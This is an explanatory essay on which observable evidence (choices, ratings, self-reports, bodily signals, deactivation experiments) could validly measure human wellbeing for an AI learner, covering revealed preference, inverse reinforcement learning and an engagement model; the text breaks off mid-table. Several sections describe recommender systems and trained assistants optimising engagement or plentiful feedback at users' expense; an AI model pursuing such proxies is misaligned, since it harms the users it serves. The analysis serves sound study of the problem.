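# What observable evidence could count as measuring human wellbeing for an AI learner

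## What is being measured, and what makes a measure valid

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. A life can be admirable, or useful to other people, without going well for the person living it. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so economists, psychologists and statisticians rely on proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for it. They have long disagreed about which proxies to trust.

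Builders of AI systems now face the same difficulty. An AI learner is a system, such as a chatbot, that adjusts its behaviour, or its estimate of what benefits people, in response to the signals it receives. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate responses and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. This works when a person can judge an answer immediately, for example by checking whether code runs. But people also ask assistants about relationships and hard decisions, where the benefit comes weeks or years later and companies rarely record it. As the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training shifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. The paper argues for an opt-in mode built around long-term wellbeing, but the signal is missing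 whether or not one wants such a product.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is thinking of quitting her job, and the assistant must decide whether to encourage her. The job pays well, but it is far from her friends and family, and she dreads Mondays. After the conversation, the assistant may have her rating of its advice and a record of how long she stayed. Months later it may learn that she resigned, and perhaps how she answers a question about her mood. The benefit of quitting is the difference between how her life goes afterward and how it would have gone had she stayed in the job, but only one of these can be observed.

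### Theories of wellbeing and the evidence each one favours

The evidence the assistant should look for depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. The division has critics, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a broader one, but Parfit's is useful here because each type of theory suggests a different kind of evidence.

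Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of an experience depended on its intensity and duration. If he was right, the assistant should want to know how the user feels from hour to hour, in the job and outside it, and mood reports or bodily signs of stress are the obvious evidence. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its occupant any experiences she liked while she lay in a laboratory believing them real. Many people would refuse to plug in. Mood data raise a similar problem. If the assistant falsely assures the user that her colleagues admire her, she may feel better all week, but it is unclear whether her life has improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone,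 since hedonists can question the intuitions behind it.

According to a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Her choices are then the natural evidence of her wellbeing. If the user resigns, she presumably preferred to, so on this theory she is better off. Economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences partly because they could infer preferences from what people chose, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people.

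Simple desire theories have trouble with cases like Parfit's drug. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and anyone who goes without it suffers severely. Someone who counts satisfied desires has to count each dose as a gain. The orphan monk raises a different problem. He has lived in a monastery since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Many desire theorists therefore say that what counts is what a person would want if fully informed. That is more plausible but much harder to measure. A user who has only ever had one employer may be in the monk's position, and a record of her choices doesn't show what she would have chosen with better knowledge.

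Objective list theorists hold that several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, benefit a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. An assistant guided by such a list would look at facts about the user's life, such as whether she sees her friends and whether she is learning anything. Critics commonly call these lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories address this objection by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. The goods are also hard to weigh against each other, though people do weigh them when they make choices, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family.

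The theories often agree. If the user wants to move home, feels better once she has, and sees her friends again, she is better off according to all of them. The choice of theory matters when the signals conflict, for instance when she is glad she quit but is lonelier and more anxious than before.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility", one used by economists and the other by Bentham. Decision utility, the economists' sense, is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and is inferred from those choices. Experienced utility, Bentham's sense, is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels while it lasts. In the paper's example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent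 between them. Anyone who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

People with ordinary memories make related mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69% chose it when asked which they would repeat. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people remember pain as roughly the average of its worst and last moments, with almost no regard for how long it lasted. Consistent with this, 17 of the 21 people whose reported pain fell clearly in the final 30 seconds chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the other 11.

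If memory gives the wrong total, what is the right one? Let *u*(*t*) be how good or bad moment *t* feels, with zero for neutral. Kahneman and colleagues make three assumptions: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole. They prove that total utility must then rank episodes by

∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

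where *v* is a function that never decreases and has *v*(0) = 0. Every minute counts, and the order of the minutes does not. Applied to the job, the formula gives full weight to six years of tolerable afternoons, even if what the user remembers is one humiliating meeting and last Friday. That application is a guess, however. The experiments covered short episodes that people sat through passively, and a career is neither.

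The volunteers' choice of the longer trial is poor evidence even of what people want when they understand the options. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues report, people who compared hypothetical descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always preferred the short one. This weakens the reply a desire theorist might make, that the volunteers wanted the longer trial and got it.

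### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a proxy measure by its reliability and validity. The construct is the unobservable attribute, such as happiness, that researchers want to measure. A measure is reliable to the degree that repeated measurements of an unchanged state give the same result. It is valid to the degree that it captures the construct and supports the uses people make of it.

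A measure can be reliable and still invalid. Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) gives the example of using bathroom scales to measure height. The scales give the same reading each time, but they don't measure height. A careless check might miss this because taller people weigh more on average, so the readings would rise with height across a large group. But if one person gained ten kilos, the scales would wrongly indicate that they had grown taller. Similarly, a proxy for wellbeing can distinguish happier people from unhappier ones fairly well, yet change for reasons unrelated to wellbeing when one person's life changes.

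Several kinds of evidence bear on validity. Content evidence concerns whether the questions cover the construct. For example, a survey on life after quitting with questions only about pay would leave out most of what matters. Convergent evidence is a correlation with other measures of the same or a related construct. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a correlation where there should be none. In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) give the example of a student wellbeing scale, which should correlate with physical health and social life but not with general intelligence. They also explain why some philosophers doubt that any such pattern could show that a scale measures wellbeing. Predictive evidence is success in forecasting later events. For example,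 low life satisfaction predicted suicide up to 20 years later in a Finnish survey cited by the Happier Lives Institute.

For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people who could not make up their minds let a virtual coin decide, and surveyed them two and six months later. "Should I quit my job" drew 2,186 tosses, more than any other major decision. At two months, people's happiness ratings correlated at 0.67 with their guesses at how happy their friends would say they were. This is weak convergent evidence, because the same person answered both questions. Happiness correlated at only 0.18 with believing that they had made the correct decision. Part of the gap may arise because the question about the decision had only three possible scores and the sample included many trivial decisions. Still, a learner that treated "I made the right choice" as a report of happiness would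 be measuring the wrong construct.

AI research has been slow to run such checks. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that recent user studies of "alignment" relied on unvalidated home-made scales, so it was unclear whether they measured alignment or something related, such as trust. The paper's own scale began with 106 items that did best in a content validity study with experts, and the finished version has convergent and discriminant evidence. But it measures perceived alignment, and a user could score the assistant highly and still be worse off because of its advice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring wellbeing. It proposes treating immediate shifts in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection to other people) as proxies for her future wellbeing. This is attractive because a company could ask about them when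 a conversation ends, but predictive evidence is needed to show whether they forecast anything about her life a year later.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of wellbeing use scales of different lengths, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of scores is. Dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD gives an effect size that readers can compare across scales, though this does not make the scales measure the same construct. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 58th percentile.

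In Levitt's data, half a point on the ten-point happiness scale was nearly one-fifth of a standard deviation (SD), so one SD was a little over two and a half points. Six months later, people who had quit their jobs were 1.89 points happier than people who had not, or about 0.7 SD. The gap is large, but quitting may not have caused it, because people who quit differ from people who stay.

The coin helps, since chance alone decided who got heads. If the toss affected happiness only through the decision, then

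effect of quitting = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share quitting after heads − share quitting after tails)

Heads raised the share who had quit by about 7 percentage points. The estimate divides by this small number, which magnifies noise along with any real effect. It comes out at 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, about two SDs, with a standard error of 2.3, so the 95% range is roughly 0.7 to 9.7. This is some evidence for the direction of the effect but very little for its size. The estimate also applies only to people undecided enough for a coin to sway them, in a sample that Levitt describes as mostly young, male and highly educated. An assistant could reasonably infer that people torn over quitting may be too cautious, but not that a particular user should quit.

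### Valid for what use

Levitt's happiness question was good enough for comparing the average answers of the heads and tails groups, because quirks that affect both groups alike cancel out. But if one user answers 8 to the same question six months after she resigns, we can learn almost nothing from that about how resigning affected her.

Measurement specialists judge validity for a particular use of scores. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in the joint standards of the main American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, which define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Some theorists object that this conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it, but an AI learner needs to know both.

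In its updated guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, dropped questions about yesterday's mood from the short set it recommends for general surveys. It still considers them valid and reliable, but only in large samples, where one person's unusually bad day has little effect on the average. An assistant talking to one user can't average across people in this way, so an unusual day could distort its measurement.

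Training demands more of a wellbeing measure than description does. The score has to be accurate for individuals and for changes the assistant caused. It also has to stay accurate once a system is optimising for it, and optimisation can break the link between a measure and its construct. A question that works well for tracking a country's mood from year to year may therefore be unfit for training.

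For the user with the job, the evidence open to a learner comes in six kinds:

- Choices, such as whether she resigns and what she does next, are evidence of benefit if people tend to choose what is good for them.
- Ratings and usage records show whether she liked the advice and came back for more.
- Stated preferences are what she says she would choose between options that someone describes to her, such as a lower salary near her family.
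- Self-reports are her own answers about her mood, her satisfaction with life or the meaning she finds in it.
- Bodily signals, such as her heart rate or facial expression, may carry traces of how she feels without her having to answer a question.
- Institutional indicators are the figures on income, employment and health that governments and other bodies compile, usually for whole populations.

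## Choices and behaviour as evidence of benefit

Suppose the user with the well-paid job stays. To treat her choice as evidence that staying is good for her, an observer has to infer from the choice that she prefers to stay, and then from that preference that staying is better for her. The first inference is wrong if she wants to resign but keeps putting off the letter. The second is wrong if she prefers to stay because her salary pays for her brother's care, although her own life would go better elsewhere.

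### Revealed preference

In papers published in 1938 and 1948, the economist Paul Samuelson sought to base a theory of demand on purchases alone, without assumptions about what goes on in a shopper's mind. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets, one with more bread and one with more cheese, and buys the bread basket, she reveals a preference for it. To satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must then never buy the cheese basket when she could afford the bread one. If her purchases also avoid longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, an economist can describe her as maximising a utility function and use that function to predict what she will buy.

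Welfare economists turned this theory of behaviour into a theory of benefit by counting what a person would choose as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two ways to defend this. One is that choices reveal a person's true objectives. The other, which they adopt, defines welfare by choice, so that choices guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". This removes the inference from preference to benefit only by definition, so a learner meant to find out what benefits people still has to check whether the things they choose are good for them.

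Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the assumption that people act only out of self-interest. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts, he thought that people may balance several aims against one another when they choose, and that their own welfare need not be the only aim. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone ill, she acts from sympathy when she tries to stop it, and doing so also serves her own welfare. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, that is commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that commitment is the greater threat to orthodox theory. An economist can fit sympathy into a utility function by letting one person's welfare depend on another's, but a committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her. If the user stays in her job out of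 duty to her brother, even though leaving would be better for her, a learner that counts her choice as a benefit to her mistakes a harm for a benefit.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that a misinformed person, even a selfish one, may prefer what is worse for her, and they conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that preferences are good evidence of what will benefit a person when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted by flaws in her thinking, and that otherwise there is little reason to satisfy them. A familiar purchase that affects nobody else may come close to meeting these conditions. A decision to quit a job is less likely to meet them, because quitting is rare, it affects other people, and its results are hard to foresee.

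Some philosophers still hold the informed version of desire theory, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports it. Even on that theory, the choices of uninformed people are at best evidence of what benefits them. Hausman's view still needs support, since Sarch (2015) argues that nobody has yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough evidence of wellbeing. Choices alone probably cannot show this, because checking their reliability requires another measure of wellbeing to compare them with.

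### When choices conflict

It is hard to infer preferences from choices when the same person chooses differently in situations that seem equivalent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. A common explanation is that people feel losses more keenly than gains, but this doesn't show which valuation, if either, is mistaken.

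Time of day can have a similar effect. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one when choosing in the late afternoon than after lunch, regardless of the hour of delivery. Presumably they were hungrier in the late afternoon, but that hunger would not change what a given snack was like a week later.

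Bernheim and Rangel's response is to keep only the rankings on which all of a person's choices agree. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", meaning features of the situation that may sway a choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of a list or the time of choosing. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options a person is willing to choose from the set *X* under condition *d*. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, when

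*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) that counts and in which both *x* and *y* are available.

*x* P\* *y* means that she never picks *y* when she could have *x*. For example, a student might value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. P\* ranks the mug above $3, because she takes the mug in both situations, and $8 above the mug, because she takes the money in both. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling.

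Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never ranks options in a circle, so a planner who follows it cannot make a series of "improvements" that ends where it began. If the person would choose an option from a set in a situation that counts, P\* never ranks another option in that set above it, and no other criterion with this property ranks a pair that P\* leaves unranked.

However, P\* may rank very few options. If the user would resign when asked on Sunday evening but stay when asked on payday, P\* does not rank the two options and cannot help with her decision. Counting more situations can remove rankings but never add any. A learner that applied P\* to everything it observed would therefore become less decisive as it gathered data.

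To sharpen the criterion, Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps off the kerb and is hit by a car coming from the right. This choice doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit, so the analyst sets it aside and relies on choices the visitor made while paying attention to the traffic. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in sound ones. Evidence that a situation is suspect must come from outside the choice data, for example from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what the person knew.

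Asking a person which of her choices she stands by doesn't resolve the conflict between them, because her answer is another choice made at a particular moment. Suppose she plans on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, then eats it. If she endorses the plan before Friday, she does so ahead of time, just as she made the plan, and the dispute is about whether choices made ahead of time deserve more weight.

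### Correcting choices for error

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had made no errors, a method known as preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers contradict one another. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a way to correct them. The doctor would estimate from the answers how far the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight the patient gives to losses, then remove both distortions and choose a treatment based on the preferences that remain. An AI assistant with a long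 record of someone's decisions could make the same calculation.

Infante and colleagues object that there may be no undistorted preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on attention, information, intelligence or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without any error in reasoning. His choice would still depend on the display, so Joe would have no hidden preference that the cafeteria could respect.

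They argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would reason. Distinguishing a fast, automatic system from a slow, reflective one does not provide that explanation. The reflective system evolved later and seems mainly to support the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

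The objection doesn't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. They also accept adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model, provided the analyst doesn't claim to have discovered what the person really wanted.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by basing it on structural rationality rather than on how someone reasons, so it doesn't require an inner agent. If structural rationality means coherence among a person's attitudes, this answers the psychological complaint better than the practical one. The student with the mug could become coherent by valuing it in both situations at $3, $7 or something in between. An assistant correcting her choices would have to pick one of these values, and coherence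 alone gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

AI researchers came to a similar problem through engineering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early version, published in 2000, searched for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperformed the alternatives.

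People make mistakes, so later methods usually assume that people choose noisily, taking an action *a* of value *V*(*a*) with probability proportional to e^*V*(*a*). If one of two options is better by 1 unit, a person who follows this rule takes it about 73% of the time. Random mistakes then do little harm because they cancel out over many observations, but systematic errors remain. For example, if the user puts off resigning week after week for a year, the method will infer that she likes her job.

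Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer when it does not know how rational a person is. They describe her by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns her goals into behaviour, including all her biases. The learner sees only her policy π, which is what she would do in each situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

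*p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any goal, if the person is assumed to make suitable errors. Further observation cannot help, because this holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

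Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function, and show that it does not rescue the inference. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
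- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she fails perfectly.

A program that contains her policy needs only a few extra lines to generate any of these explanations. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another of nearly the same length, in which she appears to want the opposite of what she wants and to act against that goal. A realistic account of human bias has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that such an account is longer than the absurd explanations.

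In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she is ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. The same call fits opposite goals, winning the hand and losing it. The first explanation implies that she misjudged Bob's hand if he has the tens, and the second implies that she misjudged it if he doesn't.

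Watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would probably settle the matter, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. A similar problem arises with a user who has kept the same job, flat and phone contract for ten years. She may value stability and choose well, or she may long for change and overestimate what she would lose. Both explanations fit everything she has done. Levitt's coin-toss study gives some support to the second explanation for people who are torn over a decision, but only because Levitt asked participants how happy they were.

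Inferring a reward function from behaviour would be much easier if people were perfectly rational. An observer who saw a perfectly rational person act in a wide enough range of environments could work out her reward function up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, neither of which changes her preferences. Because real people are not perfectly rational, a learner needs assumptions about their goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

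Researchers have tried several assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences. The most common is noisy rationality, which treats mistakes as random and fails when they are systematic. Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated their strength together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a model of planning that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. A learner could also look inside the decision process. Anyone who could read the algorithm Alice follows would see whether she was basing her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if they knew what the algorithm's variables stood for, which would be hard to establish for a human brain.

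People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, which a learner could try to adopt. But judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and they can change when someone hears an argument. A learner with no assumptions cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does, but a false assumption can also do serious harm, because it may make the learner confident in a wrong conclusion.

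### An impulsive and a reflective user

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, make inferences from behaviour on a vast scale. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...* that these systems track what people choose among the options they notice, which can differ from what they would choose with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. For example, many users click on online outrage even though they complain about it.

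Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict. They assume a company that wants only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and they treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's own. The user sees a stream of items, such as short videos. After each item, with probability *p*, the impulsive system is hooked and she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether she stays.

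While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective system. Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something worth *W*. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*, and once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Her session therefore has two parts. The part she wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains her *v* − *W* per item. Then she carries on for as long as the impulsive system keeps her there, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and loses *W* on each. Altogether,

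expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective system also decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if the expected net value is negative. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, she wants 10 items, which are worth 5 units more than whatever else she would have done. The rest depends on *p*:

| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to her |
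|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions grow by three items and she loses three units of value. The company sees steady improvement until *p* passes five-sixths, when she quits. If the company can vary only *p*, the content that maximises session length leaves her with no benefit.

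Longer sessions can also accompany greater benefit. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the company raises *q* from 0.9 to about 0.923 by finding videos that hold her interest for longer. Her sessions grow from 11 items to 14, and their net value rises from 4 to 5.5. The harmful change lengthened her sessions by the same amount, so the company cannot tell the two changes apart by session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the most beneficial for only two reasons. It may be more "moreish", meaning that it has a higher *p*, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while benefiting her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

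Engagement is still a good proxy when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. If *p* never exceeds α and the value per item always lies within β of some figure *v*₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content for her) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If *p* never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth 1.5, the loss is at most about 0.08 units, which is trivial compared with a session worth 5. This limit rises quickly once item values differ. If they vary by up to 0.05 in either direction and the best session lasts ten items, the limit is about 1.1.

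A company could use other data, such as surveys of users after their sessions, to find out whether it meets these conditions. It would need to check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, not just whether satisfied users stay longer. In the model, with *p* = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, a 20-item session is worth about 8 units on average and a 10-item session about 3, because long sessions mostly happen when the user stays interested. Yet making the content more moreish would lengthen her sessions and leave her worse off.

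If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming. Reminders to take a break also provide evidence, because a user who leaves as soon as one appears had probably already lost interest.

These results assume that the reflective system is the authority on what is good for the user. Armstrong and Mindermann say every learner needs a normative assumption of this kind, but Infante and colleagues would doubt that the reflective system always has settled preferences. The assumption is plausible for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it, but less so for someone who, on reflection, disapproves of every pleasure.

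The model also assumes that the user correctly predicts how much she will benefit from a typical visit. Under that assumption, her decision to open the app is better evidence of benefit than anything she does inside it. If habit also brings her back, that decision is not reliable evidence either, and researchers have to find out what happens to people who stop using the product.

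## Experiments that test whether use tracks benefit

If a product benefits the people who use it, they should fare worse without it. Researchers can test this by paying some users, picked at random, to give the product up and comparing their wellbeing with that of users who kept it. The selection has to be random, as in Levitt's coin toss, because lonely or depressed people may use a product more than other people do.

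### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users to name the smallest payment they would accept for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. A computer then made each user an offer. Those who had asked for less than the offer received the full amount offered if they stayed off Facebook, and the others kept their accounts and received nothing. Because the offer did not depend on the sum they named, users had no reason to overstate or understate it.

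After the economists weighted the sample to resemble Facebook users in general, the median payment users demanded to give up Facebook for four weeks was $100, and the mean was $180. Economists commonly treat such a payment as the value of the product to its user. By that standard, four weeks of Facebook were worth $31 billion to Americans.

About a third of participants got an offer of $102 to leave Facebook, and nearly everyone else got an offer of zero. Among the 61% who had asked for less than $102, chance decided who left. After four weeks, those who left scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of self-reported wellbeing, with the largest gain, 0.12 SD, in life satisfaction. Answers to daily text messages asking people how they felt at that moment showed no clear effect. About 80% of those who left said deactivating had been good for them.

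People had asked for money to give up Facebook but felt slightly better without it. They may have misjudged how it affected them. The model of the impulsive and reflective user assumes that she correctly predicts how much a visit will benefit her. But Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, and it made them feel worse.

If misjudgement were the whole explanation, a month off Facebook should have sharply reduced how much money people wanted for staying off it. The economists asked everyone, before and after the four weeks, how much they would want for staying off for the next four. Compared with the control group, those who had left Facebook lowered the amount by at most 14%. They also reported using the Facebook app 23% less a few weeks later. However, among iPhone users, who read the figure off their phones instead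 of estimating it, the drop in use was only 8% and could easily have been chance.

The experiment also tests more directly whether the payments people demand track how much Facebook benefits them. If they do, people who demand more should gain less from leaving, or end up worse off. Allcott and colleagues found no reliable difference in wellbeing effects between people who had asked for more and people who had asked for less. But the comparison included only people who asked for less than $102. The experiment's main weakness as a guide to users in general is that this excludes the 39% who asked for more, who may be the people Facebook benefits most.

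### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but Meta could not block the results. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and combined the answers into an index. Six weeks off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the one-week group, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041.

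The control group also deactivates, for one week, so that everyone is in a study about quitting social media and goes through the process of leaving. Without this, people told to quit may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it, and may drop out more often than people who give nothing up. The disadvantage is that the comparison measures only the five extra weeks. If the first week off brings a lasting benefit, both groups have it and the estimate excludes it.

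The Instagram result is statistically fragile. Its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the true effect were zero, was 0.016. The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests about three would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Adjusting for the number of tests gives a value of 0.14 for Instagram, above the 0.05 threshold the team had registered in advance, and 0.002 for Facebook. Someone who cared only about mood from the start could reasonably prefer the unadjusted figure.

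The dispute over size is harder to settle. An effect of 0.060 SD moves the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The average change across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, a review of 419 randomised trials of psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, found an average gain of 0.27 SD.

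*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025) reports psychologist Christopher Ferguson's objections to the study, which had spread on social media as proof that quitting Instagram improves mental health. Ferguson puts the threshold for distinguishing a real psychological effect from noise at 0.21 SD, and for an effect that people might notice in their lives at 0.41 SD. He adds that the study's three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that studying the weeks before an election reveals little about ordinary use.

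A fixed threshold for noise makes little sense if noise means sampling error, which shrinks as samples grow. The 95% range around the Facebook estimate runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD, so chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the effect. Ferguson has a stronger case if noise includes systematic bias, which a large sample doesn't reduce. A slight tendency to give the expected answer could produce an effect this small, and the one-week control group makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. As for the election, Allcott and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on people's political engagement, but they had no experiment from a quieter period for comparison.

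Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and participants had to be willing to leave for $25 a week. Phone records from about a quarter of participants show that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, while people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram estimate therefore compares Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and is little evidence of how Instagram compares with time offline.

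### The collective trap

People who pay to keep a product may still wish that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this among American college students, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in their main samples. They first asked how much each student would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then described a mass deactivation that would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university, and asked how much the student would want to be paid to leave if the researchers had asked all the other participants to leave too. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants, including the student, deactivate at once.

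| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
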